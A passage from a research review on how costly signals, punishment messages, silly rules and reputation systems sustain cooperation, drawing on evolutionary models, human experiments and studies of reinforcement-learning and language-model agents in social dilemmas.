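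Expensive signals still raised cooperation in most settings, but average earnings fell as signals became more expensive. A shorter account, *Fear of Punishment Promotes the Emergence of Cooperation and Enhanced Social Welfare* (2020), reports that signalling failed to improve cooperation only when punishment was highly efficient and signals were expensive. When punishing cost more than 2 points, earnings dropped sharply even with cheap signals.

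In the model, an agent can signal only after it has punished, so false signals are impossible. A strategy that signalled without punishing would save k each time it met an ordinary defector, and fearful defectors would still cooperate with it. It would earn more than real punishers as long as any ordinary defectors remained. As it spread, fearful defectors would lose by heeding the signal, because they could defect against false signallers without being fined.

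Cimpeanu and Han describe their model as working without reputation, but fearful defectors have to know which agents have advertised a fine, so the signal is in effect a reputation that lasts for one generation. The fearful defectors' reaction to the signal is built into their strategy, whereas a reinforcement learner would have to learn that the signal predicts a fine.

### Signalling before punishing together

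A signal can also help punishers find one another. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled agents that punish only if enough others will join them. This too is an evolutionary model, but its agents stay together in groups of 18 for an average of 25 rounds. The first round has three stages:

1. Each punisher pays to signal that it is willing to punish. Non-punishers do not signal.
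2. Each punisher counts the signals. If at least τ others have signalled, it cooperates, apart from occasional lapses. If not, it defects.
3. If there were enough signals, the punishers act together against everyone who defected.

Later rounds have no signalling stage. Punishers punish if enough others punished after the last defection, and both types mostly cooperate once they have seen defectors punished.

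Let c be the cost of cooperating. In the main version, a punisher loses 1.5c by signalling, and its target loses 1.5c when punished. A lone punisher would lose another 1.5c by punishing one defector, but m punishers would lose 1.5c/m² each. Four of them would therefore lose about 0.09c each, or 0.375c in total. A punisher that finds too few partners still loses the 1.5c for its signal, but avoids the further loss from punishing in vain.

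These signals coordinate the punishers, so they can be useful even in a population where no defector fears them. Non-punishers ignore the signals and defect until the group has actually punished them.

Punishers do better than non-punishers only in groups with exactly the threshold number of punishers. Such a group can enforce cooperation only if every punisher takes part. If there are more punishers, any one of them could stop punishing and keep the benefits. The model therefore settles on a mixture of types.

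When group members were unrelated, punishers could spread only once they were fairly common. They could spread from rarity when members were slightly related (a relatedness of 0.07, an estimate for human foraging groups), the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, and each punisher acted only if a set number of others, between one and three, joined it. With a threshold of three others, four punishers in a group of 18 were enough for punishment to go ahead. Groups then achieved about two-thirds of the gains available at higher thresholds.

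Boyd and colleagues also checked whether liars could exploit the signal. A liar signals and cooperates in the first round but never punishes, so it can help trigger punishment that others carry out. The researchers calculated how much the signal must reduce the sender's payoff for liars to earn no more than non-punishers in that round, and a reduction of 1.5c was enough in every case they present. Agents that cooperated when they saw enough signals, but never signalled or punished, did replace the original non-punishers. The share of punishers stayed about the same because punishers were still needed to reach the threshold.

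Advance payments to a punishing institution can work as signals in a similar way. In the evolutionary model in *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014), when nobody could react to these payments, pool punishment could evolve only if agents were free to stay out of the game, and it was stable only if the institution also punished those who did not pay for it.

### Do learners find honest signals?

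The agents in these models start with strategies for sending signals or responding to them. *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) has reinforcement learners learn both kinds of strategy in the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith designed to explain honest signals of need. The game raises the same question of whether agents will accept a lower payoff to reveal something about themselves, although it involves no punishment.

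One player, the beneficiary, may be thirsty, and the other, the donor, has water. The beneficiary can signal at a cost, and the donor can give the water or keep it. Each player values its own survival plus r times the other's, where r is how closely they are related. In Maynard Smith's solution, the beneficiary signals only when thirsty and the donor gives only in response to a signal. Later theorists pointed out another stable outcome, in which the donor always gives and the beneficiary never signals.

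Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had two Q-learners play 500 rounds together, the first 50 random, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The beneficiary could choose no signal, a weak one costing 0.25 or a strong one costing 0.75. The next table shows how often the agents learned the policies that theory predicts when given the best-performing learning parameters.

| Relatedness | Donor's chance of survival if it gives | Beneficiary never signals | Donor's predicted policy |
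|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 83.3% of runs | Always keeps: 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 46.1% | Always gives: 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 82.4% | Always gives: 48.2% |

In all three settings, the beneficiary's most common policy was never to signal. In the second setting, giving the water reduces the donor's chance of survival by only 0.1 and raises the beneficiary's by at least 0.9. The donor values that gain at 0.72 or more, so it should give whether or not it sees a signal.

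However, honest signalling had little chance in this experiment. In each run the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so a signal could not reveal a change in its need. The donor's Q-table recorded the previous round's moves, so the donor could respond to a signal only one round late. The results are good evidence that learners tend to drop a costly signal that brings them nothing, but they don't establish whether learners would keep a signal that others needed. To test this for threats, researchers would have to mix punishers with non-punishers, allow both to send the same signal, and let their partners see it before choosing a move.

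Agents may also give up points to send signals that are not honest. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) presents an evolutionary model with 100 signals that mean nothing at the start. Each signal loses the sender between 0 and 0.5 points. Agents inherit a tendency to send particular signals and a rule for which signals to answer with cooperation.

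In their Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner's cooperation is worth at least 3 points to the sender, six times the cost of the costliest signal. By the condition hb > θ, a signal that reliably attracts cooperation is worth sending for both cooperators and defectors, so its cost cannot keep defectors from using it. Costly signals still spread. A signal that happened to attract cooperation became more common until defectors exploited it, then it lost its effect and others replaced it.

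This turnover sustained some cooperation, but defection remained more common. In most encounters, one agent cooperated and the other defected. Agents cooperated more when they interacted only with neighbours on a grid. Cooperation was nearly complete in the stag hunt, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, so no agent gained by exploiting a successful signal.

A simplified version of the model that tracked only average frequencies predicted no cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers got partial cooperation by adding a bonus of up to 1.4 points for cooperating with senders of rare signals, and a smaller bonus for sending them. They chose these bonuses separately for each game, so the calculation shows that protecting rare signals would be enough to produce partial cooperation, but not how much protection the full model provides.

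### Committing to a signalling rule

A punisher has to sacrifice something to signal honestly, because other agents could otherwise imitate the signal. It can sacrifice much less if it commits to a signalling rule before it knows whether it will want to punish. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a state that wants to deter an attack. Only the defender knows whether it is resolved (will fight if attacked) or unresolved (will give way).

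Suppose the disputed territory is worth 10 to an unresolved defender, and the certainty of resistance would deter 60 per cent of challengers. If the unresolved defender passed for resolved, it would keep the territory 60 per cent of the time, which is worth 6. A resolved defender must therefore spend 6 to distinguish itself. This is the same condition, hb > θ, with h = 0.6 and b = 10.

If the defender chooses a rule in advance that assigns one action to each type, and the challenger sees the rule, an unresolved defender can no longer imitate a resolved one, because the rule determines what it does. The two actions only need to look different, so the resolved type can use the available signal that reduces its payoff least, for example by 0.1.

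If the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, it does better still by having the unresolved type send the signal, so that the absence of a signal indicates resolve. With an 80 per cent chance of being resolved, its expected cost is 4.8 without commitment, 0.08 if the rule makes the resolved type pay 0.1 to signal, and 0.02 if the unresolved type pays instead.

Sawada and colleagues compare this with a threat that carries a penalty only if the defender backs down. In the same example, an unresolved defender that bluffs keeps the territory 60 per cent of the time and has to back down otherwise. Bluffing stops being worthwhile once the penalty reaches 15, because the expected penalty (0.4 × 15 = 6) then cancels the expected gain. If the defender can make the penalty that large, threats work better than spending, even with a signalling rule, because no defender bluffs or loses anything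 by signalling. But a large enough penalty can force unresolved defenders to fight when they would rather give way. If the penalty is too small to stop bluffing, challengers sometimes test a threat that turns out to be real. In both cases there is more fighting than with the signalling rule.

The researchers suggest that a state could bind itself with laws and automated algorithms. Software agents might do this more easily, because a designer can fix an agent's signalling rule and let others inspect it. A reinforcement learner that keeps adjusting its signals to its rewards has no such commitment, and it would tend to learn to make false threats if they increased its rewards.

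### Saying what the punishment is for

An agent that loses reward may not know which of its actions caused the loss. In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues tested whether a message about the expected conduct makes punishing people more effective. They assigned 144 students in Valencia to groups of four, which played 30 rounds of a public goods game with an endowment of 20 units per round. Everyone could see what each member had contributed. In rounds 11 to 20, twelve groups could punish, twelve could send messages and twelve could do both. The researchers call the combination a sanction.

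A punisher spent 1 unit to take 3 from another member. Messages were free and followed a template, "One should contribute X", with one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was what one should do, or failing to do so would have consequences. In the groups that could send messages but not punish, the last reason was an empty threat.

| Average contribution | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
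|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Punishment only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

In rounds 11 to 15, messages alone worked about as well as messages with punishment, but the effect of messages alone then faded. Groups with punishment alone contributed less than groups with both, although they punished almost six times as often. Groups with both earned 31 per cent more in rounds 11 to 20 than groups with punishment alone. Their contributions also stayed higher in the last ten rounds, when nobody could punish or send messages.

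The comparison with punishment alone needs some caution because groups that later had both options were already contributing about 2 units more in the first ten rounds, roughly half of the later gap of 3.8 units. The initial difference was not statistically significant, but each condition had only twelve groups. Andrighetto and colleagues also mention an experiment by Marco Janssen and others with freer communication, in which cooperation lasted longer when people could only communicate than when they could also punish.

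To explain their results, Andrighetto and colleagues built simulated agents with two motives. One is to take whatever action has brought the highest reward. The other is to follow the group's rule, and it grows stronger as the agent sees others obey the rule, send messages about it or punish violations. These agents are not pure reward learners, because seeing a message or punishment can make them more cooperative even if it doesn't affect their own rewards.

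The simulations reproduced the main pattern. Punishment alone gave the agents little information about the rule, so they mostly followed their rewards. Messages alone strengthened the motive to comply at first, but this motive weakened when violations went unpunished. After round 20, cooperation declined faster among the simulated agents than among people. The researchers had built the motive to comply into the agents and set its strength using data from people, so the match makes their explanation plausible but doesn't rule out others.

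Punishment can also lose its meaning if people suspect the punisher's motives. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) found in experiments that paying third parties to punish caused the people they punished to contribute less to others. They argue that the payment obscures what the punishment would otherwise reveal about the punisher's motives and the group's norms. Dasgupta and Musolesi's reinforcement learners, by contrast, cooperated only when punishing was profitable. Those learners responded to the loss of reward and had no concept of the punisher's motives.

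### The same deduction under four names

Language models can respond to the wording of a punishment as well as to its effect on their earnings. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested both with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. Four agents played ten rounds and received 20 tokens each round. Each token put in the common pool returned 0.4 tokens to every member. After seeing the contributions, an agent could spend one token to remove three from another member, who would not be told which agent was responsible.

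In the human experiments the study used for comparison, a punishment stage raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among the language-model agents, it lowered them at all six model sizes, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents' tendency to punish high contributors may be one reason. But the largest drop occurred in the 3-billion-parameter model, where punishment bore almost no relation to contributions, so this tendency cannot fully explain the declines.

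The study then kept the payoffs the same and changed only the name of the deduction. The next table gives the average contributions in the final round, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model size | No punishment stage | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
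| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Of the four labels, "punishment" led to the highest contributions at three model sizes and the lowest at the fourth. Only one of the sixteen combinations of label and size, "fee" in the 7-billion-parameter model, ended with higher contributions than the game without a punishment stage, and the difference was less than half a token.

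The study concludes that the agents contributed less because of the deduction's economic cost, not its name. The figures do rule out the simple explanation that the harsh word "punishment" puts agents off, but the name still mattered. In the 14-billion-parameter model, contributions differed by almost 5 tokens depending on whether the deduction was called "points" or "punishment", more than twice the drop that the study set out to explain. The agents may also have punished more than the data show, because the software recorded any answer it could not read as a decision to punish nobody.

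None of the four labels specified what an agent had done wrong. The message in *Punish and Voice* stated the expected contribution and a reason for it, whereas the language-model agents had to infer the rule from anonymous deductions.

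## Beliefs about how many others punish

An agent deciding whether to break a rule, or whether to stay in a group whose rules protect it, needs to estimate how often others punish. It can build this estimate from the signals and punishments it sees. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) models agents that use signals of punishment to decide whether to stay in a group.

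These agents know the rules, the payoffs and how often each kind of interaction occurs, but not θ, the share of members who punish. They estimate θ with Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and then calculate their best choice rather than learning it by reinforcement.

### A group that depends on bystanders

Each member is permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher. Every period has five steps:

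1. Each member decides whether to take part or leave. Leaving pays 0.
2. The members who take part form random pairs, and chance selects a rule for each pair.
3. Each punisher pays c to signal that it will punish a violation. Everyone sees the signals.
4. Chance makes one member of each pair the potential victim and the other the bystander.
5. A potential violator from outside the group obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.

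If the rule matters to the victim, the victim gains R when the violator obeys and loses R when it doesn't. The bystander gains nothing either way.

| Member | Victim, with a punisher as bystander | Victim, with a non-punisher as bystander | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | R − c | −R − c | −c |
| Non-punisher | R | −R | 0 |

Punishment never happens, because potential violators obey whenever the bystander would punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest thinking of victims as always willing to punish but unable to do so effectively unless the bystander joins in.

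The steps and table above follow the paper's description in words, which its payoff formulas contradict. In the formulas, a punisher gains c as a bystander, and a non-punisher gains c as a victim. These signs are probably a mistake, because they would make each agent's signalling costs average out to zero over the two roles, yet signalling costs made a large difference in the simulations. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) rewrote the formulas for the conference version but kept the signs.

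### Updating a belief about punishers

Each agent represents its belief about θ as a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β). The parameters α and β work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers the agent has already met. The mean, α/(α + β), is the probability the agent assigns to its next partner being a punisher. After each meeting, the agent adds 1 to α if its partner signalled and 1 to β otherwise.

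Suppose two agents both initially expect 60% of others to punish, but one holds the weak belief Beta(1.2, 0.8) and the other the strong belief Beta(30, 20). Each then meets one punisher and three non-punishers.

| | Weak belief | Mean | Strong belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(1.2, 0.8) | 0.60 | Beta(30, 20) | 0.60 |
| Punisher | Beta(2.2, 0.8) | 0.73 | Beta(31, 20) | 0.61 |
| Non-punisher | Beta(2.2, 1.8) | 0.55 | Beta(31, 21) | 0.60 |
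| Non-punisher | Beta(2.2, 2.8) | 0.44 | Beta(31, 22) | 0.58 |
| Non-punisher | Beta(2.2, 3.8) | 0.37 | Beta(31, 23) | 0.57 |

The weak belief counts for only two earlier meetings, so four new ones change it a great deal. The strong belief counts for fifty.

### When to leave the group

A victim gains R with probability θ and loses R with probability 1 − θ, for an average of (2θ − 1)R. Ignoring the reward lost to signalling, an agent gains on average from membership if θ is above 0.5. The agent with the weak belief now estimates θ at 0.37, so it expects to lose by staying for another round. It may still do better to stay, because it will learn more about the group and can leave later.

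In a simpler example, an agent believes that either everyone in its group punishes, with probability 0.4, or nobody does. The agent is always the victim, R is 1, signalling is free and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it stays for one round, it loses 0.2 on average (0.4 − 0.6) but learns which kind of group it is in. If everyone punishes, it stays and earns 1 in every later round, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 at the start. If nobody punishes, it leaves. Staying for the first round is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.4 × 9 = 3.4, whereas leaving at once is worth 0.

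Leaving is permanent in the model. An agent outside the group sees no more signals, so its belief doesn't change, and if leaving was its best choice before, it still is. Mathematicians call this kind of decision an optimal stopping problem. In the form given by Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, adapted to an agent that is always the victim and signals for free, the value of a belief is

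V(α, β) = max{0, (2p − 1)R + γ × [p × V(α + 1, β) + (1 − p) × V(α, β + 1)]}

where p is the mean of the belief. The 0 is the value of leaving. The other option adds the expected payoff of the next round to the discounted value of the belief the agent will hold afterwards.

The Gittins index offers a quicker way to decide whether to stay in the group. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it as a way of comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For an option that pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, the index is the guaranteed payment per round that the agent would value equally. If gains and losses in the group are the same size and leaving pays 0, the choice is equivalent to one between this option and a guaranteed 0.5 per round. The agent should therefore stay if the index is above 0.5.

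The next table gives the index for several beliefs. The values for γ = 0.99 are from Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*. All but the last of the values for γ = 0.75 are John Gittins's from 1979, as reproduced in *Gittens Index* (2019). The last follows from the value for Beta(1, 3).

| Belief | Mean | Index at γ = 0.75 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
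|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Beta(2, 6) | 0.25 | below 0.32 | 0.45 |

The agent should leave under all of these beliefs at γ = 0.75, but only under the last at γ = 0.99. Beta(1, 3) and Beta(2, 6) have the same mean, but the second rests on more evidence, so the agent has less reason to expect further meetings to change its estimate for the better. The agent whose estimate fell to 0.37 should also leave at γ = 0.75 and stay at γ = 0.99.

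### Silly rules as extra evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules from silly ones. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. A silly rule, such as a dress code, is one that is enforced but that has no direct effect on anyone's welfare when people obey it.

Their main example comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers on their arrows. One man used bright feathers and made his arrows much longer than the others did, and the group mocked him for it. The feather rule is called "silly" because breaking it did nobody any material harm, but it still has meaning for the Awá, who associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors.

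In the model, a victim gains and loses nothing when a silly rule applies, but punishers still signal, so each of these interactions provides evidence about θ without exposing the victim to a loss. The density d is the probability that an interaction falls under a silly rule.

These silly interactions are additional to the important ones and do not replace them. Ten interactions at d = 0.9 take the same time as one at d = 0, so an agent should discount less from one interaction to the next. Its adjusted discount factor is

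1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.9, this is 0.99. Important interactions are then ten times rarer, but the discounted number of all interactions rises from 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent's expected total from important interactions stays the same.

Silly rules can therefore change whether an agent should leave a group. A density of 0.96 raises a discount factor from 0.75 to 0.99. If signalling is free, an agent with the belief Beta(1, 2) should leave a group without silly rules but stay in one with that density. It will see 25 signals or failures to signal for each important interaction, so it can learn a lot before it risks much.

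Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that when signalling is free, the value of perfect information goes to zero as d approaches 1. This value is how much better an agent would do on average if it knew θ from the start. Their proof uses a simple plan in which the agent stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then makes a final decision.

| Density | Interactions before deciding | Expected number of important ones |
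|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.01 |

As d approaches 1, the agent sees more and more signals but expects fewer and fewer important interactions. In the limit, it learns θ exactly without risking anything. It also loses almost nothing by waiting, because the adjusted discount factor is close to 1. Knowing θ in advance would then bring no further benefit.

This benefit depends on silly interactions being added to the important ones. If they replaced important ones, the discount factor would stay at γ, and the agent would leave at the same beliefs as it would without silly rules. At d = 0.9, it would earn a tenth as much.

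### Stable groups, false alarms and real declines

To see what happens when signalling is not free, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, with 1,000 groups for each setting and R equal to 1. Each timestep was long enough for an average of one important interaction per agent, so it contained one interaction at d = 0 and ten at d = 0.9. They counted a group as surviving while it had at least two members.

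| Simulation | True share of punishers | Starting belief | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 0.6 | Beta(30, 20) | More departures when signalling is expensive |
| False alarm | 0.6 | Beta(1.2, 0.8) | More groups survive if signalling is cheap |
| Real decline | 0.4 | Beta(1.2, 0.8) | Groups collapse sooner if signalling is cheap |

In the stable group, members already have a good estimate of θ, so silly rules add cost but little useful information. With a signalling cost of 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their size. At lower costs, groups with more silly rules also survived.

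The payoffs explain this pattern. An agent is the victim half the time, so at θ = 0.6 it gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per timestep on average. A punisher that signals in every interaction has a signalling cost of c/(1 − d) per timestep. With c = 0.02, that is 0.02 without silly rules, 0.1 at a density of 0.8 and 0.4 at 0.95. Punishers therefore lose by staying once the density exceeds 0.8. (The paper also says that only bystanders bear this cost, which would halve these amounts and move the limit to 0.9.) Non-punishers have no signalling cost, but they too lose by staying if the punishers leave.

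In the false alarm, the group has the same share of punishers as before, but its members are less confident in their estimate of that share. About one in 40 will happen to meet four non-punishers in a row at the start, which lowers the mean of their belief from 0.6 to 0.2. Silly rules help because members see many more signals before they have risked much in important interactions. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75 per cent of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survived for 250 timesteps, with an average population of 50. At lower densities, even the groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilised.

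About a quarter of the high-density groups still collapsed, although membership was worthwhile at the start. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) explains that even an optimal learner can settle permanently on a worse option, because it stops collecting evidence about any option it gives up. Here, an agent can correct the mistake of staying too long, but not the mistake of leaving too early. Departures can also change the actual share of punishers, which the agents assume to be constant.

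In the real decline, only 40 per cent of members are punishers, so an agent loses 0.1 per timestep on average and should leave. Members begin with the same weak belief, whose mean of 0.6 is now too high. Groups with many silly rules had mostly collapsed after a few timesteps, while groups with fewer took considerably longer. The cost of signalling, 0.0005 in these runs, can explain little of this difference. A punisher at a density of 0.9 lost at most 0.005 per timestep to signalling, a twentieth of the 0.1 it was already losing.

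Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this rapid collapse adaptability. It benefits members in the model because they can only stay or leave. They cannot recruit punishers or become punishers themselves, so the simulations don't show whether early warning would help a group recover.

### Why punishers would pay to signal

The signals are honest by assumption, and an agent's type never changes. The payoffs give no agent a reason to be a punisher. When a bystander's signal prevents a violation, only the victim benefits, and the bystander loses c. An agent's own signal doesn't help it when it is the victim. If agents could choose, each would earn more by keeping c and relying on others to signal, which is second-order free riding. The model shows what agents can learn when the set of punishers is fixed, but it doesn't explain why some agents are punishers. *Silly rules improve the capacity of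 agents to learn stable enforcement* studies that question using reinforcement learners that choose whether to punish.

To support their assumption about signals, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the model of coordinated punishment by Boyd and colleagues. But a punisher in that model signals only once per group, and signalling lowers the sender's payoff enough to make lying unprofitable. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2018 model, punishers signal in every interaction, and silly rules help only if each signal lowers the sender's payoff very little. Non-punishers would gain nothing by faking these signals in the model as it stands, but they would if, for example, group members preferred to deal with punishers.

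The information comes from the signals, not from the silly rules themselves, so in the model a regular roll call at which punishers signalled their willingness to punish would work just as well. Silly rules have an advantage over a roll call only if they let members see whether others actually punish.

### When silly rules mislead

A punisher in the model enforces every rule, so its behaviour under a silly rule exactly predicts its behaviour under an important one. Real agents might criticise someone's clothes but avoid confronting a dangerous driver. Suppose 90 per cent of members enforce silly rules and only 40 per cent enforce important ones. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, an agent that lumps all its observations together will estimate the share of punishers at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. It will stay in a group where it loses on average, and adding more silly rules will make it more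 confident in its wrong estimate.

Agents can also underestimate how many others punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that people might lose some of the information that silly rules provide if many artificial agents that ignore those rules, such as self-driving cars, joined their group. People might also underestimate how many members enforce important rules. Suppose 60 per cent of members enforce important rules but only 40 per cent enforce silly ones. If 90 per cent of an agent's observations involve silly rules and it pools them with the rest, it will estimate that 42 per cent of members enforce the rules. It may then leave a group that was worth staying in.

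An agent could avoid both mistakes by keeping separate counts for the two kinds of rule, but then silly rules would not help it learn about important ones any faster. It would also have to know which rules are which. The agents in the model can tell them apart, but *Societal and technological progress* assumes that people generally cannot do so reliably, partly because violating either kind of rule brings the same social punishment.

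An agent that mistakes silly rules for important ones can also overestimate the value of signalling. With θ at 0.6, a density of 0.9 and a signalling cost of 0.02, a punisher gains 0.01 per interaction before signalling costs, so it loses 0.01 overall. If it believed every rule was important, it would expect a gain of 0.1 before costs and would stay until it noticed its payoffs were lower than expected.

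### How language models respond to signs of enforcement

Potential violators in the 2018 model don't need to estimate the risk of punishment, because they see the bystander's signal. Outside that model, agents usually have to infer the risk from what happened to others. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports how often language-model agents complied with a rule after seeing a peer get fined or escape a fine. The table below averages results over seven models, each with about 25 trials per condition.

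| Size of the fine | No information about a peer | Peer received a fine | Peer escaped a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69% | 91% | 47% |
| Large | 98% | 97% | 93% |

With a small fine, one example of a peer being fined raised compliance by about 22 percentage points, and one example of a peer escaping a fine lowered it by about the same amount. With a large fine, either example changed compliance by less than 5 points. This fits the deterrence condition, qf > g, since a large fine f can deter even if the agent believes that the probability of punishment q is low. The models varied widely. For small fines, Nemotron 3 Super complied in every trial after a peer was fined and in 6 per cent after a peer escaped, while GPT-OSS-120B complied at least 91 per cent of the time in both cases. The fines came from an authority rather than from other group members. The study measured compliance, not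 beliefs, and some agents may have taken a peer's escape as a sign that the rule didn't matter.

Agents may also have to work out what the rule is. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a language-model newcomer in a group that enforced an arbitrary rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others refused to share their reasoning about the exam questions they were all answering. Newcomers with only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even though following it would have improved their answers. Newcomers with an added component for inferring rules did better, but they also copied habits that nobody enforced, even when the researchers penalised them for it.

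Not knowing the rules makes it harder for an agent to estimate how many others punish. An agent that knows the rules can count an unpunished violation as evidence of weak enforcement, but one that doesn't know them cannot tell whether the group failed to punish a violation or allows the behaviour.

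## Telling cooperators from defectors

In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents can count the punishers because every punisher signals. An agent trying to tell whether a particular partner is a cooperator or a defector usually has less information, because it sees only some of the partner's moves and even a cooperator occasionally defects by accident.

Simulated agents can hold a belief about a partner's type in three forms:

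- A public reputation score is a mark, such as "good" or "bad", that everyone can read. A rule updates it after each encounter.
- An explicit probability is the agent's own estimate that its partner belongs to a particular type.
- A learned memory consists of numbers inside a neural network that change as the agent watches others play. No number stands for reputation by design, but the agent's later moves depend on what it has seen.

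### Inferring a type from noisy moves

Suppose cooperators cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds and defectors in 20 per cent, and an agent starts out believing its partner is equally likely to be either. By Bayes' rule, each cooperative move multiplies the odds that the partner is a cooperator by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each defection multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. The last column of the table shows a public score that records only the latest move.

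| Partner's move | Odds of a cooperator | Probability of a cooperator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | None |
| Defects | 0.13 | 0.11 | Bad |
| Cooperates | 0.56 | 0.36 | Good |
| Cooperates | 2.53 | 0.72 | Good |
| Cooperates | 11.39 | 0.92 | Good |

After the defection, the agent needs to see two cooperative moves before it again estimates that the partner is more likely than not to be a cooperator, while the score recovers after one. The score is easier to share and read, but it misclassifies a cooperator after a single accidental defection and a defector after a single cooperative move.

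Both methods can misclassify a partner whose behaviour depends on whom it meets. An agent that cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors by withholding cooperation will look like a defector to an observer that sees only its moves against defectors.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 1 point more in a single round whatever the partner does. So learning that the partner is a cooperator can change a selfish agent's best move only if that move has later consequences.

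### Rules for assigning reputations

A reputation can supply those consequences, because future partners will see it. The simplest rules assign an agent a new mark based on its move and its partner's current mark. With two moves and two marks, each rule covers four cases, so there are 16 possible rules. The next table shows four of them.

| What the agent did | Image scoring | Stern judging | Simple standing | Shunning |
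|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Defected against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Defected against a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The worked example used image scoring. Stern judging also considers whether the partner was good or bad. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) points out that stern judging leaves only one correct action towards each partner, which is to cooperate with a good partner and defect against a bad one.

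The difference between image scoring and stern judging matters after a mistake. Suppose A defects by accident and gets a bad mark, and B then withholds cooperation from A. Under image scoring, B gets a bad mark too, so B's next partner withholds cooperation from B and also gets a bad mark. Under stern judging, B keeps its good mark because A's mark was bad, and A regains a good mark by cooperating with the next good agent it meets.

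Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when Q-learners that already cooperate on the basis of reputation will continue to do so. In their game, a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b. The game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 has this form, with c = 1 and b = 3. Let q be the probability that an agent sees its partner's mark. An agent that defects against a good partner saves c now, but at its next meeting it loses b if the new partner sees the bad mark. Cooperating is better when

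γq > c/b

where γ is the discount factor. For c = 1 and b = 3, γq must exceed 1/3. This result is for image scoring, with agents that always defect against bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones. Geng and colleagues also studied eight well-known rules that consider the partner's mark, each paired with a matching strategy. When agents nearly always see the marks, all eight pairs are stable if γ > c/b.

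### Q-learners with a ready-made reputation system

Learners may not reach cooperation even when it is stable. Anastassacos and colleagues used stern judging for the ten Q-learners described earlier, which cooperated so little. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under this rule, because a good mark brings no benefit if nobody treats good agents better. The learners also have to discover what the marks mean, since the game has no built-in rule to cooperate with "good" agents rather than "bad" ones.

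The researchers tried two remedies. One was to add fixed agents that always cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. The other was to give learners an extra reward, which the paper calls introspective, equal to what their policy would earn against a copy of itself. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, two copies that cooperate earn 4 each, and two that defect earn nothing. The next table gives the results for this benefit-to-cost ratio.

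| Who assigns the marks | Remedy | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| A central observer using stern judging | None | Hardly better than with a useless rule |
| | 20% fixed agents | Reliably established |
| | Introspective reward | At most 75% |
| | 5% fixed agents and introspective reward | At least 90% |
| The agents themselves | None | Agents defect |
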